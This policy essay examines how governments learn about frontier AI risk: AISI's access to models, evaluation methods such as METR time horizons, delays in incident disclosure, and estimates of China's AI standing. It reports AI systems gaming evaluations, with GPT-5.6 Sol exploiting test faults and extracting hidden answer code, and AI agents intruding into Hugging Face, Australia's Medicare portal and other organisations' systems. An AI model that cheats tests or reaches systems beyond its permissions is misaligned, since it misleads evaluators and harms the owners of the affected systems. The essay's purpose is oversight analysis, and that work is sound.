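In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about this in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In a letter published that month, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Later that month, there were reports of the White House's request to Anthropic and OpenAI.

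On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models". He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon and did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express, ministers had never confirmed that AISI lost access to frontier models more widely.

AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and published results on 28 September. In between, it could still test any model already on sale and read whatever Anthropic published about Mythos 5.1. But it could not run its own tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards removed, as it had with Astra. If Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.1 was only slightly better at hacking than the previous model, British officials could not have checked this independently.

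How much this mattered depends on who else had the model. If nobody outside the United States could use Mythos 5.1, a criminal gang abroad couldn't easily use it to attack a British hospital. The immediate danger was therefore smaller than the headlines suggested. Britain mainly lost time. If AISI had found a new method of attack in September, the National Cyber Security Centre could have told hospitals and power companies to prepare before other developers caught up or Anthropic offered the model more widely.

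Narayan said he was "very confident" that testing would continue, but that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution seems right, because AISI's agreements are with the companies and are voluntary. A developer that wants to honour its agreement may still give way to its own government.

In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, says Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. This would give ministers some leverage over a developer that wants British customers. It would help less if Washington gave the developer a conflicting order, since the developer would surely obey the American government. Britain might then lose the product as well as the chance to test it.

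Even uninterrupted access would leave a gap, because AISI's agreements cover the period before a model's release. Companies now use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. A model that no outsider has examined can therefore help build its successor. AISI pointed this out to Burnham, and ai-monitor argues that such internal use undermines rules that apply only when a product reaches the market. To close the gap, developers would have to tell AISI when they start using a new model in their own research.

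### The Prime Minister's other advisers

Rowland Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was "not a priority" for Burnham as he prepared to take office. By November, Burnham was calling it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since July. A direct line from AISI is of little use if the Prime Minister isn't interested in using it. The changes he has made since July give other ministers more reason to raise the subject.

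Narayan attends Cabinet and works from both the Cabinet Office and the business and science department, so he can raise an AISI finding with the whole government. But he is only one minister among many, and few of his colleagues have a reason to read a technical report on a model they have never used. The new AI committee should help, because the ministers for health, defence and the economy can consider the evidence there together, and Burnham, as chair, can make them act on it.

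But Burnham asked the committee both to seize the opportunities of AI and to manage its risks, and its members will include ministers who want investment and ministers who worry about security. That mix is appropriate for a body that makes decisions, but it is also a reason for AISI to give its findings directly to the committee, before any department summarises them.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives ministers knowledge of real attacks, which AISI cannot. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that very little is known about how criminals use AI, and the NCSC is well placed to find out. According to ITPro, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may be because victims have become better at spotting AI's involvement or more willing to report it, so a minister should ask who decides that an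 attack was AI-assisted, and how.

After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions took services offline in late November, some news outlets reported a tentative judgement as fact. Downing Street said that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools, and that investigations were continuing. ITPro called the attack "AI-fuelled" and Engadget called it "AI-powered". They may be right, but a minister who relied on the news would have thought the matter settled while the Prime Minister was still waiting for the investigation he had ordered.

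After AISI's latest hacking test, the NCSC also advised organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. The second recommendation is unusually helpful to non-specialists, because a minister can act on it simply by asking when the department last did its analysis.

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser can advise the Prime Minister and the Cabinet on any scientific subject and bring in outside specialists. That breadth is useful when an AI problem becomes a biological or engineering one. But the adviser's office doesn't have AISI's tests and would normally have to ask AISI what a new model can do. The office may help most by questioning AISI's reasoning, because someone should check how the institute got from company data to a warning about 2027.

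### What Parliament can find out

Parliament has kept its technology office, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, while Congress closed its own. The office writes short briefings for MPs and peers, and members of both Houses sit on its board. Its staff draw on published research and interviews with specialists. They can explain to an MP what recursive self-improvement means, but they cannot examine an unreleased model, and they also cover every other field of science.

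MPs also depend on what the government decides to show them. Peter Kyle, then Science Secretary, promised in *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025) to keep both Houses up to date on AISI's work. In November 2026 MPs could read AISI's advice to the Prime Minister within a day or so of it being written, along with Burnham's two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). This was unusually open, but it was Burnham's choice, and a Prime Minister who disliked AISI's conclusions could have kept them private.

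Select committees can ask for more information, but sometimes have to wait for it. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July to meet AISI and did not get the request confirmed until September, when it wrote to de Zoete asking for "urgent arrangements". The change of prime minister in July and Parliament's usual summer recess may explain the delay. But it came in the weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when MPs had most reason to want AISI's opinion.

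Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, put her own questions to Narayan on 4 September in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what developers had to report after such an incident, whether he thought those requirements were adequate, how confident the government was in the tests that companies run before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Committee chairs often ask ministers things they already know in order to get a reply on the record, so the questions don't show that Onwurah lacked the answers. She told Narayan that she would publish his reply.

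AISI could also publish a regular list of the models it has received, with dates, without revealing any secrets. MPs spent part of September trying to find out whether AISI had lost access to new models, and they could have learned this from such a list. It would also show whether companies were handing over their models later each time.

Campaigners provide some of the advice that official advisers do not. In addition to its briefings and list of signatories, ControlAI had lawyers help it write a full bill on powerful AI, which it presented to Downing Street, according to its *Campaign Statement*. An MP with three staff could not produce such a bill, and would still need someone with no stake in it to explain what it left out. The parliamentary science office is probably best placed to do that.

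### Advisers who join the companies

In her letter, Onwurah also raised the case of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister who chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Anthropic appointed Clifford to what Onwurah described as a global lobbying role, and he intended to remain ARIA's chairman. She called this "a clear conflict of interest".

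She asked Narayan what assessment the government had made before it agreed that Clifford could hold both positions, and what would keep people confident in ARIA's independence. She also asked how it would prevent him from passing on commercially valuable information, deliberately or not, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusing him from particular decisions. She requested a reply by 18 September.

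Recusal works when the conflict is narrow. If Anthropic applied for an ARIA grant, Clifford could leave the room. Recusal works less well when much of an agency's research involves AI, because a decision to fund one approach may help or hurt Anthropic even if the company isn't mentioned. Clifford also can't forget what he reads as ARIA's chairman, and he may learn which ideas look promising before anyone publishes them. That knowledge would be useful in his other job, representing Anthropic, whether or not he meant to use it.

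Sunak's case was easier than Clifford's because he became a senior adviser to Anthropic after he had left Downing Street, whereas Clifford meant to go on holding public office while Anthropic paid him. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* therefore deals mostly with Sunak's past conduct and contacts. It records that he had met the company once as Prime Minister, at a roundtable, and might have come across it at larger events. Officials found no suggestion that he had taken any decision in office in the hope of a job.

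The US government went to the other extreme when it forced Collin Burns out of CAISI even though he had given up his Anthropic shares. Removing people like him makes recruitment harder, but a government that lets the head of a public agency work for a developer will struggle to persuade MPs that its advice is independent, even when it is. The obvious compromise is to hire people from the companies and require them to cut their financial ties first. Burns had met that condition, and Clifford could have met it by giving up one of his two jobs.

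## Whether governments can see AI capabilities rising in time

Even well-briefed leaders can learn only what someone has measured. The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Hours are easier to picture than a benchmark score, which makes the measure useful to ministers but also easy to misread.

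### How testers estimate a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals, who average about five years' experience, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long each task takes people from the geometric mean of the successful times, or from expert estimates where it has no reliable times. It then gives the model each task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a task takes people. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

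The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. An invented model with h = 2 hours and b = 1 would succeed on 50 per cent of two-hour tasks, 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. One adviser could truthfully tell a minister that its horizon is two hours, and another that it is 30 minutes, if the second used an 80 per cent standard.

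A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which AI agents usually finish much faster. METR timed people who were new to each task, so someone who already knew the project might need far less time. METR also chooses tasks with clear instructions that a program can score. Models do worse on messier work, so an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could replace an employee for a day.

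The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the times people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. But a consistent error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 10 hours might be about 4 hours or 23.

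Some doublings of an AI's time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks which take people half an hour are not much harder for AI than tasks which take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

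### When models outgrow the tests

To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time, testers need tasks that the model often fails. The best models now fail so few of METR's tasks that the estimate depends on a handful of results, and since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. AISI has the same difficulty. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, only six of its narrow cyber tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

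Cheating makes the problem worse. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In some tasks Sol exploited faults in the test to learn about hidden checks, and in another it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR got three very different results, depending on how it scored those attempts:

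| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work, and METR considered none of the three numbers robust. METR's usual rule is sensible for a company deciding whether to rely on the model for a job. A minister worried about agents breaking into systems should be less comfortable with that rule, because a successful cheat is evidence of that ability.

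METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Those scores may well have been accurate, but METR's assessment was not very independent, because its own test had failed and it used the developer's figures instead.

METR has since tried harder tests. In an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff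 found none of them useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Those two judgements are hard to reconcile, and scoring will probably stay this rough wherever a program cannot check the answer.

Longer tasks are also expensive to prepare. Timing five professionals on one month-long task would take about 800 hours of paid work, and METR would need many such tasks to draw a reliable curve.

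### How fast a briefing ages

AISI's estimates for cyber tasks show how quickly a correct briefing can become misleading. AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. By May, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had far exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

November's doubling time of 8 months means growth by a factor of about 2.8 in one year and 8 in two. February's doubling time of 4.7 months means factors of about 5.9 and 34. A minister who planned on the November figure would have expected less than half the growth implied by the February figure over one year, and less than a quarter over two.

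The February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5 months when AISI left out models one at a time, so it didn't depend on one unusual model. AISI also calculated 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. The starting date makes more difference. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used METR's method on hacking tasks. It got a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Ministers should ask what period a doubling time covers before comparing it with another.

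Briefings can go out of date even when no company has launched a new product. After AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview, it received a later version under the same name. That version took over both of AISI's simulated company networks, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had taken over before, in 3 of 10. METR's chart, which many people treat as a record of the best models, still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 in early September, months after AISI tested it. METR warns readers not to treat the chart as complete, and says that a single evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

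AISI's horizons probably understate what models can do, because AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. But its simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI does not claim to know how the models would do against a well-defended network. Ministers can therefore be confident that the ability is growing quickly, but much less confident about what it could do to a particular hospital.

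### Experts have been wrong in both directions

A leader who cannot measure the next model might ask forecasters. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Specialists in AI risk have made the same mistake. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, expected AI to speed up AI development by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though its own team had not expected much acceleration.

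Forecasters on the website Metaculus, by contrast, later judged that they had expected general AI too soon, and moved their dates further into the future. In late July 2026, their median date for the more demanding of two definitions of general AI was October 2032. Nobody can check the accuracy of that forecast yet, and the later dates may turn out to be less accurate than the ones they replaced.

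*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, looks too slow on one measure and too fast on another. From METR's estimate for Anthropic, thezvi calculates that the speed-up is several months ahead of the scenario. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says the scenario overestimated, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real tasks that models can now complete inside AI companies. A forecaster can evidently be right about the pace of benchmark gains but badly wrong about what the models are good for.

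### What experts disagree about now

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, sets out the case that AI is speeding up AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader range was 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with considerable uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

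METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, but companies can also spend more on many other things, including people and experiments.

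Naam's main objection is that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. He calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a more impressive picture of the same company. Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that its agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 per cent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. This is compatible with Naam's 16 minutes, because success can fall slowly as tasks get longer, so an agent that completes nearly half of three-hour tasks may reach 80 per cent only on very short ones. Success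 also depended on the kind of task, with OpenAI's agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users.

After METR's report, several forecasters moved their forecasts earlier. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi. Thezvi puts the chance of fully automated AI research by superintelligent systems in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent. Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing.

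Both sides accept that models are doing more AI research than a year ago and that they are better at work a program can check. They disagree about how much this carries over to other work. A Prime Minister can't settle that, but officials can watch for evidence. Naam's case would weaken if OpenAI's agents began to complete long, messy tasks reliably, and METR's would weaken if Anthropic's progress slowed once it was no longer catching up. Whoever is right, thezvi's advice to make plans that work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027 seems sound.

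### How long governments waited to hear of incidents

Governments can learn what models can do from accidents as well as tests, but in 2026 they sometimes heard about accidents late. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The government has since said it knows of no access to personal medical records, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*.

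Two other cases allow a rough comparison. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.

| Incident | Start | First disclosure | Delay |
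|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September | 84 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July | 5 days |
| Anthropic's tests | April | Anthropic told the public on 30 July | 3 to 4 months |

Some of these delays end with a private warning to a government and others with a public announcement, so they are not directly comparable. Still, the quickest disclosure came from a victim that detected the attack on its own. A government that relies on developers to report their own incidents should expect to wait longer.

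Most of the delay in the Medicare case came before OpenAI discovered the agent's access. The access went unnoticed for between 44 and 74 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found it, and OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. A law requiring developers to report within three days would have removed most of the reporting delay but would not have led OpenAI to find the access sooner. Faster detection would require developers to monitor their agents better or governments to detect the intrusions themselves. At AISI's February rate, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete would have grown by about half over the full 84 days.

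### What only the companies can see

Outsiders could not have measured Anthropic's acceleration from its public products. thezvi notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9 times, using three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's earlier published estimate, which did not include the newest models, was 1.7 times. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model also told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, but outsiders without its access could not have obtained them.

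The public version of a company's report can also sound more certain than the private one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version said it was plausible that the overall factor exceeded two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An official with only the public version would have had less reason to suspect this.

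The limits on METR's access affected the public more than METR. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details might show other developers how to go faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. OpenAI had similar power over the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, because it could legally have stopped METR from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but that the public should not mistake the arrangement for formal oversight.

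McCandlish's argument is a fair reason to keep a training method from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a government that already handles classified information. Officials might leak the method, or favour one company over another, but governments accept similar risks when they inspect banks and weapons laboratories.

Some laws already require disclosure. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. California's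 definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an intrusion like the one in Australia might not qualify. Reports under these laws also go to the authorities that passed them, so they do little to inform ministers in London or Canberra.

Britain has no equivalent. Ministers are looking at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, alongside the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. But in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, said the plans contained no obligation on developers. Any reporting duty might fall only on the victims, such as hospitals and power companies. A hospital can report an intrusion, but it may be unable to tell that an AI agent was responsible, or whose agent it was.

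Governments would need developers to report more than incidents to notice that research is accelerating. OpenAI itself says the law should require AI companies to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. Outsiders could use these indicators to compare companies if the companies used the same definitions, which they currently don't. Lawmakers could also require companies to give government testers a confidential version containing details too sensitive to publish. Anthropic already has a fuller private version of its August report, so sending it to CAISI and AISI would take little extra work.

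## Whether leaders judge China's position correctly

American policy on Chinese AI rests on four beliefs: that the two countries are in a race, that China is close behind, that a shortage of advanced chips is its main constraint, and that its leaders want AGI as much as American laboratories do. Restricting chip sales may have little effect if the President is wrong about the shortage, and a President who misjudges China's aims may refuse an agreement that Beijing would have kept. British ministers, who have little say over chips, mostly need to know how soon Chinese models will match today's best hacking abilities and whether China would join the international effort that Burnham wants.

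Some senators evidently think Congress lacks the facts about China's AI capabilities. In August 2026 Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), which would require the executive branch to report every year on how many AI chips China makes, what share of them work, and how much computing power its five most capable organisations have. The report would also cover what China does to prevent a loss of control over AI. Intelligence agencies may already have some of these figures, but legislators probably don't receive them regularly, since they would then have little need for a law to obtain them.

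### How far behind Chinese models are

In spring 2026, a politician could have read that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was either two or eight months behind the best American models, depending on the source. CAISI (2026) tested it in five fields, including hacking and mathematics, and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, the model looked as good as American models released two months earlier.

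CAISI's figure is more believable because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and some of them were private, so no developer could have trained a model on them. It combined the results with a method from school examinations, in which each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, then checks when American models reached the Chinese model's ability. On its published scale, where 200 points triple the odds of success, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve more than 90 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

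Percentage scores can hide a large gap between American and Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one mathematics test and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on a set of difficult hacking challenges they scored 32 and 71. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the performance gap between the US and China at 2.7 per cent, which sounds small. A minister can't tell how many months that gap represents, or how much danger it implies, without knowing how hard the test was.

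UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers only hacking. It puts the Chinese model GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on short tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the simulated network. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests.

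AISI also found that the gap had narrowed, from between six and ten months for most of 2025. But progress sped up over roughly the same period. AISI's estimate of the time it takes for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete to double fell from eight months to 4.7. Taking the middle of each range, an eight-month gap at the slower rate means the leading models can complete tasks twice as long as the trailing models can. A 5.5-month gap at the faster rate means tasks 2.25 times as long. China may therefore be fewer months behind than before, even though its models' capabilities have fallen slightly further behind.

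Politicians have chosen among these estimates. In an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that Chinese models were "potentially only 3-6 months behind". The letter was about CAISI but did not mention CAISI's eight-month estimate. That estimate predated Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model from Moonshot AI, so Khanna may have had reason to prefer a smaller number.

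Lutnick, by contrast, announced that CAISI's tests proved Kimi K3 was behind America's leading models, but the tests covered only hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) did find a wide gap there. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a test on 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. Yet it completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, so it could probably break into a small, badly defended company. A British minister responsible for hospitals should care more about that one success than about the American lead. CAISI published the assessment in July despite being told in June to stop publishing, so the restriction evidently had exceptions.

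| Measure | What it compares | Result | Decision it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models in five fields | About 8 months | How large a lead export controls are protecting |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, on hacking only | 4 to 7 months | How soon public services must strengthen their defences |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models from any country | About 4 months | Whether to restrict the release of open-weight models |
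| Stanford's AI Index, 2026 | Performance of American and Chinese models | 2.7 per cent | Very little without details of the test |
| Stanford's AI Index, 2026 | Private investment in AI | About 23 times as much in the US | Whether Chinese developers could afford to keep up |

Epoch AI's four-month estimate is for open-weight models in general, although most of the leading ones are Chinese. Its estimate for Chinese models was closer to seven months, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. A politician who quotes four months as the American lead over China understates it by almost half.

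These comparisons also leave out the stronger models that American companies use internally before release, so the real lead is probably longer. But it could be much shorter if China is stealing American models. Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is taking their parameters, which would give it fuller access than Washington has. He offers no evidence of this, but neither CAISI's tests nor AISI's could rule it out.

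### What DeepSeek's six million dollars bought

Politicians had less help in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best on several benchmarks. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it had built R1 from, put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, while American companies were spending billions on AI. The comparison alarmed investors, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

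DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It stated in the report that the total excluded earlier research and experiments. The total also left out salaries, the price of buying the chips, and the additional training that turned V3 into R1. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American export rules. Washington restricted them in October 2023.

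Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry and welcomed the prospect of getting the same results for less money. He was right that American companies had a serious competitor. But the $5.576 million covered only one training run, not everything a company needs to spend to reach that point. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that the reported figure left out other costs, and that V3's cost was roughly what one would expect from the steady fall in training costs. Amodei competed with DeepSeek and wanted tighter chip controls, so he had two reasons to play down its achievement, but anyone could check his point about the missing costs in DeepSeek's own report.

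The episode was also poor evidence for some commentators' conclusion that export controls had failed, because DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that the first version of the rules allowed. To avoid these mistakes, a President would have needed only an adviser who asked what the price included and when the company got the chips, not an understanding of the model's design.

Scepticism about cheap Chinese AI also went out of date. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that in 2025 tests DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones on cost as well as performance and security. By spring 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. AISI estimated that a long hacking run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The American model got further for the money, but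 that may not matter to a criminal who can make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

DeepSeek was not China's leading developer for the whole of that time. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model and noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at that level. A minister who follows only one famous company will miss some of the competition.

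### Whether chips hold China back

The House Select Committee on the CCP argued that China cannot make frontier chips "at the scale, yield, or sophistication its ambitions require". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, broadly agrees. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports that the commission still sees a significant gap in computing power, mainly because of American export restrictions.

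Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, explained the manufacturing problem to the House committee. Chan studies China at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Chinese factories can't buy the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits, so they print each layer in several passes on older machines. This ruins more chips and makes the working ones more expensive. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the newer machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

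Chinese companies are nonetheless making a lot of chips. Chan reported that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and that Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips. Domestic chips had 41 per cent of the Chinese market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90 per cent before 2023. Huawei now says it outsells Nvidia in China, though Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that the company gave no sales figures.

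Chinese chipmakers can gain market share at home even as China's total supply of computing power falls. In an invented example, Nvidia sells China 900 units of computing power and Chinese companies supply 100. Export controls then cut Nvidia's sales to 150, and Chinese companies double their output to 200. Their share rises from 10 to 57 per cent, but China's total supply falls by 65 per cent, from 1,000 units to 350. A politician shown only the market shares could wrongly conclude that the controls had failed.

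Total computing power would be a better guide, but most of the public figures come from companies with something to sell. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that customers have deployed more than 1,000 of its Ascend 910C super-nodes, which link many chips into one system. If they are all the 384-chip version, they contain more than 384,000 chips. That figure excludes Nvidia chips in China and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

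Customers' behaviour is more informative. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. But leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips, and Huawei has raised the price of one Ascend chip by 60 per cent, citing component shortages, according to Inc. Russia. If Chinese chips were plentiful and good enough for training, Huawei would struggle to charge that much more, and DeepSeek would need Nvidia less.

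Money also constrains Chinese AI developers. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, while, when Chan testified, four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Stanford's investment comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since it leaves out government money, and China has a new state-backed venture fund of $138 billion. Still, even without export controls, most Chinese developers could not afford what Microsoft buys.

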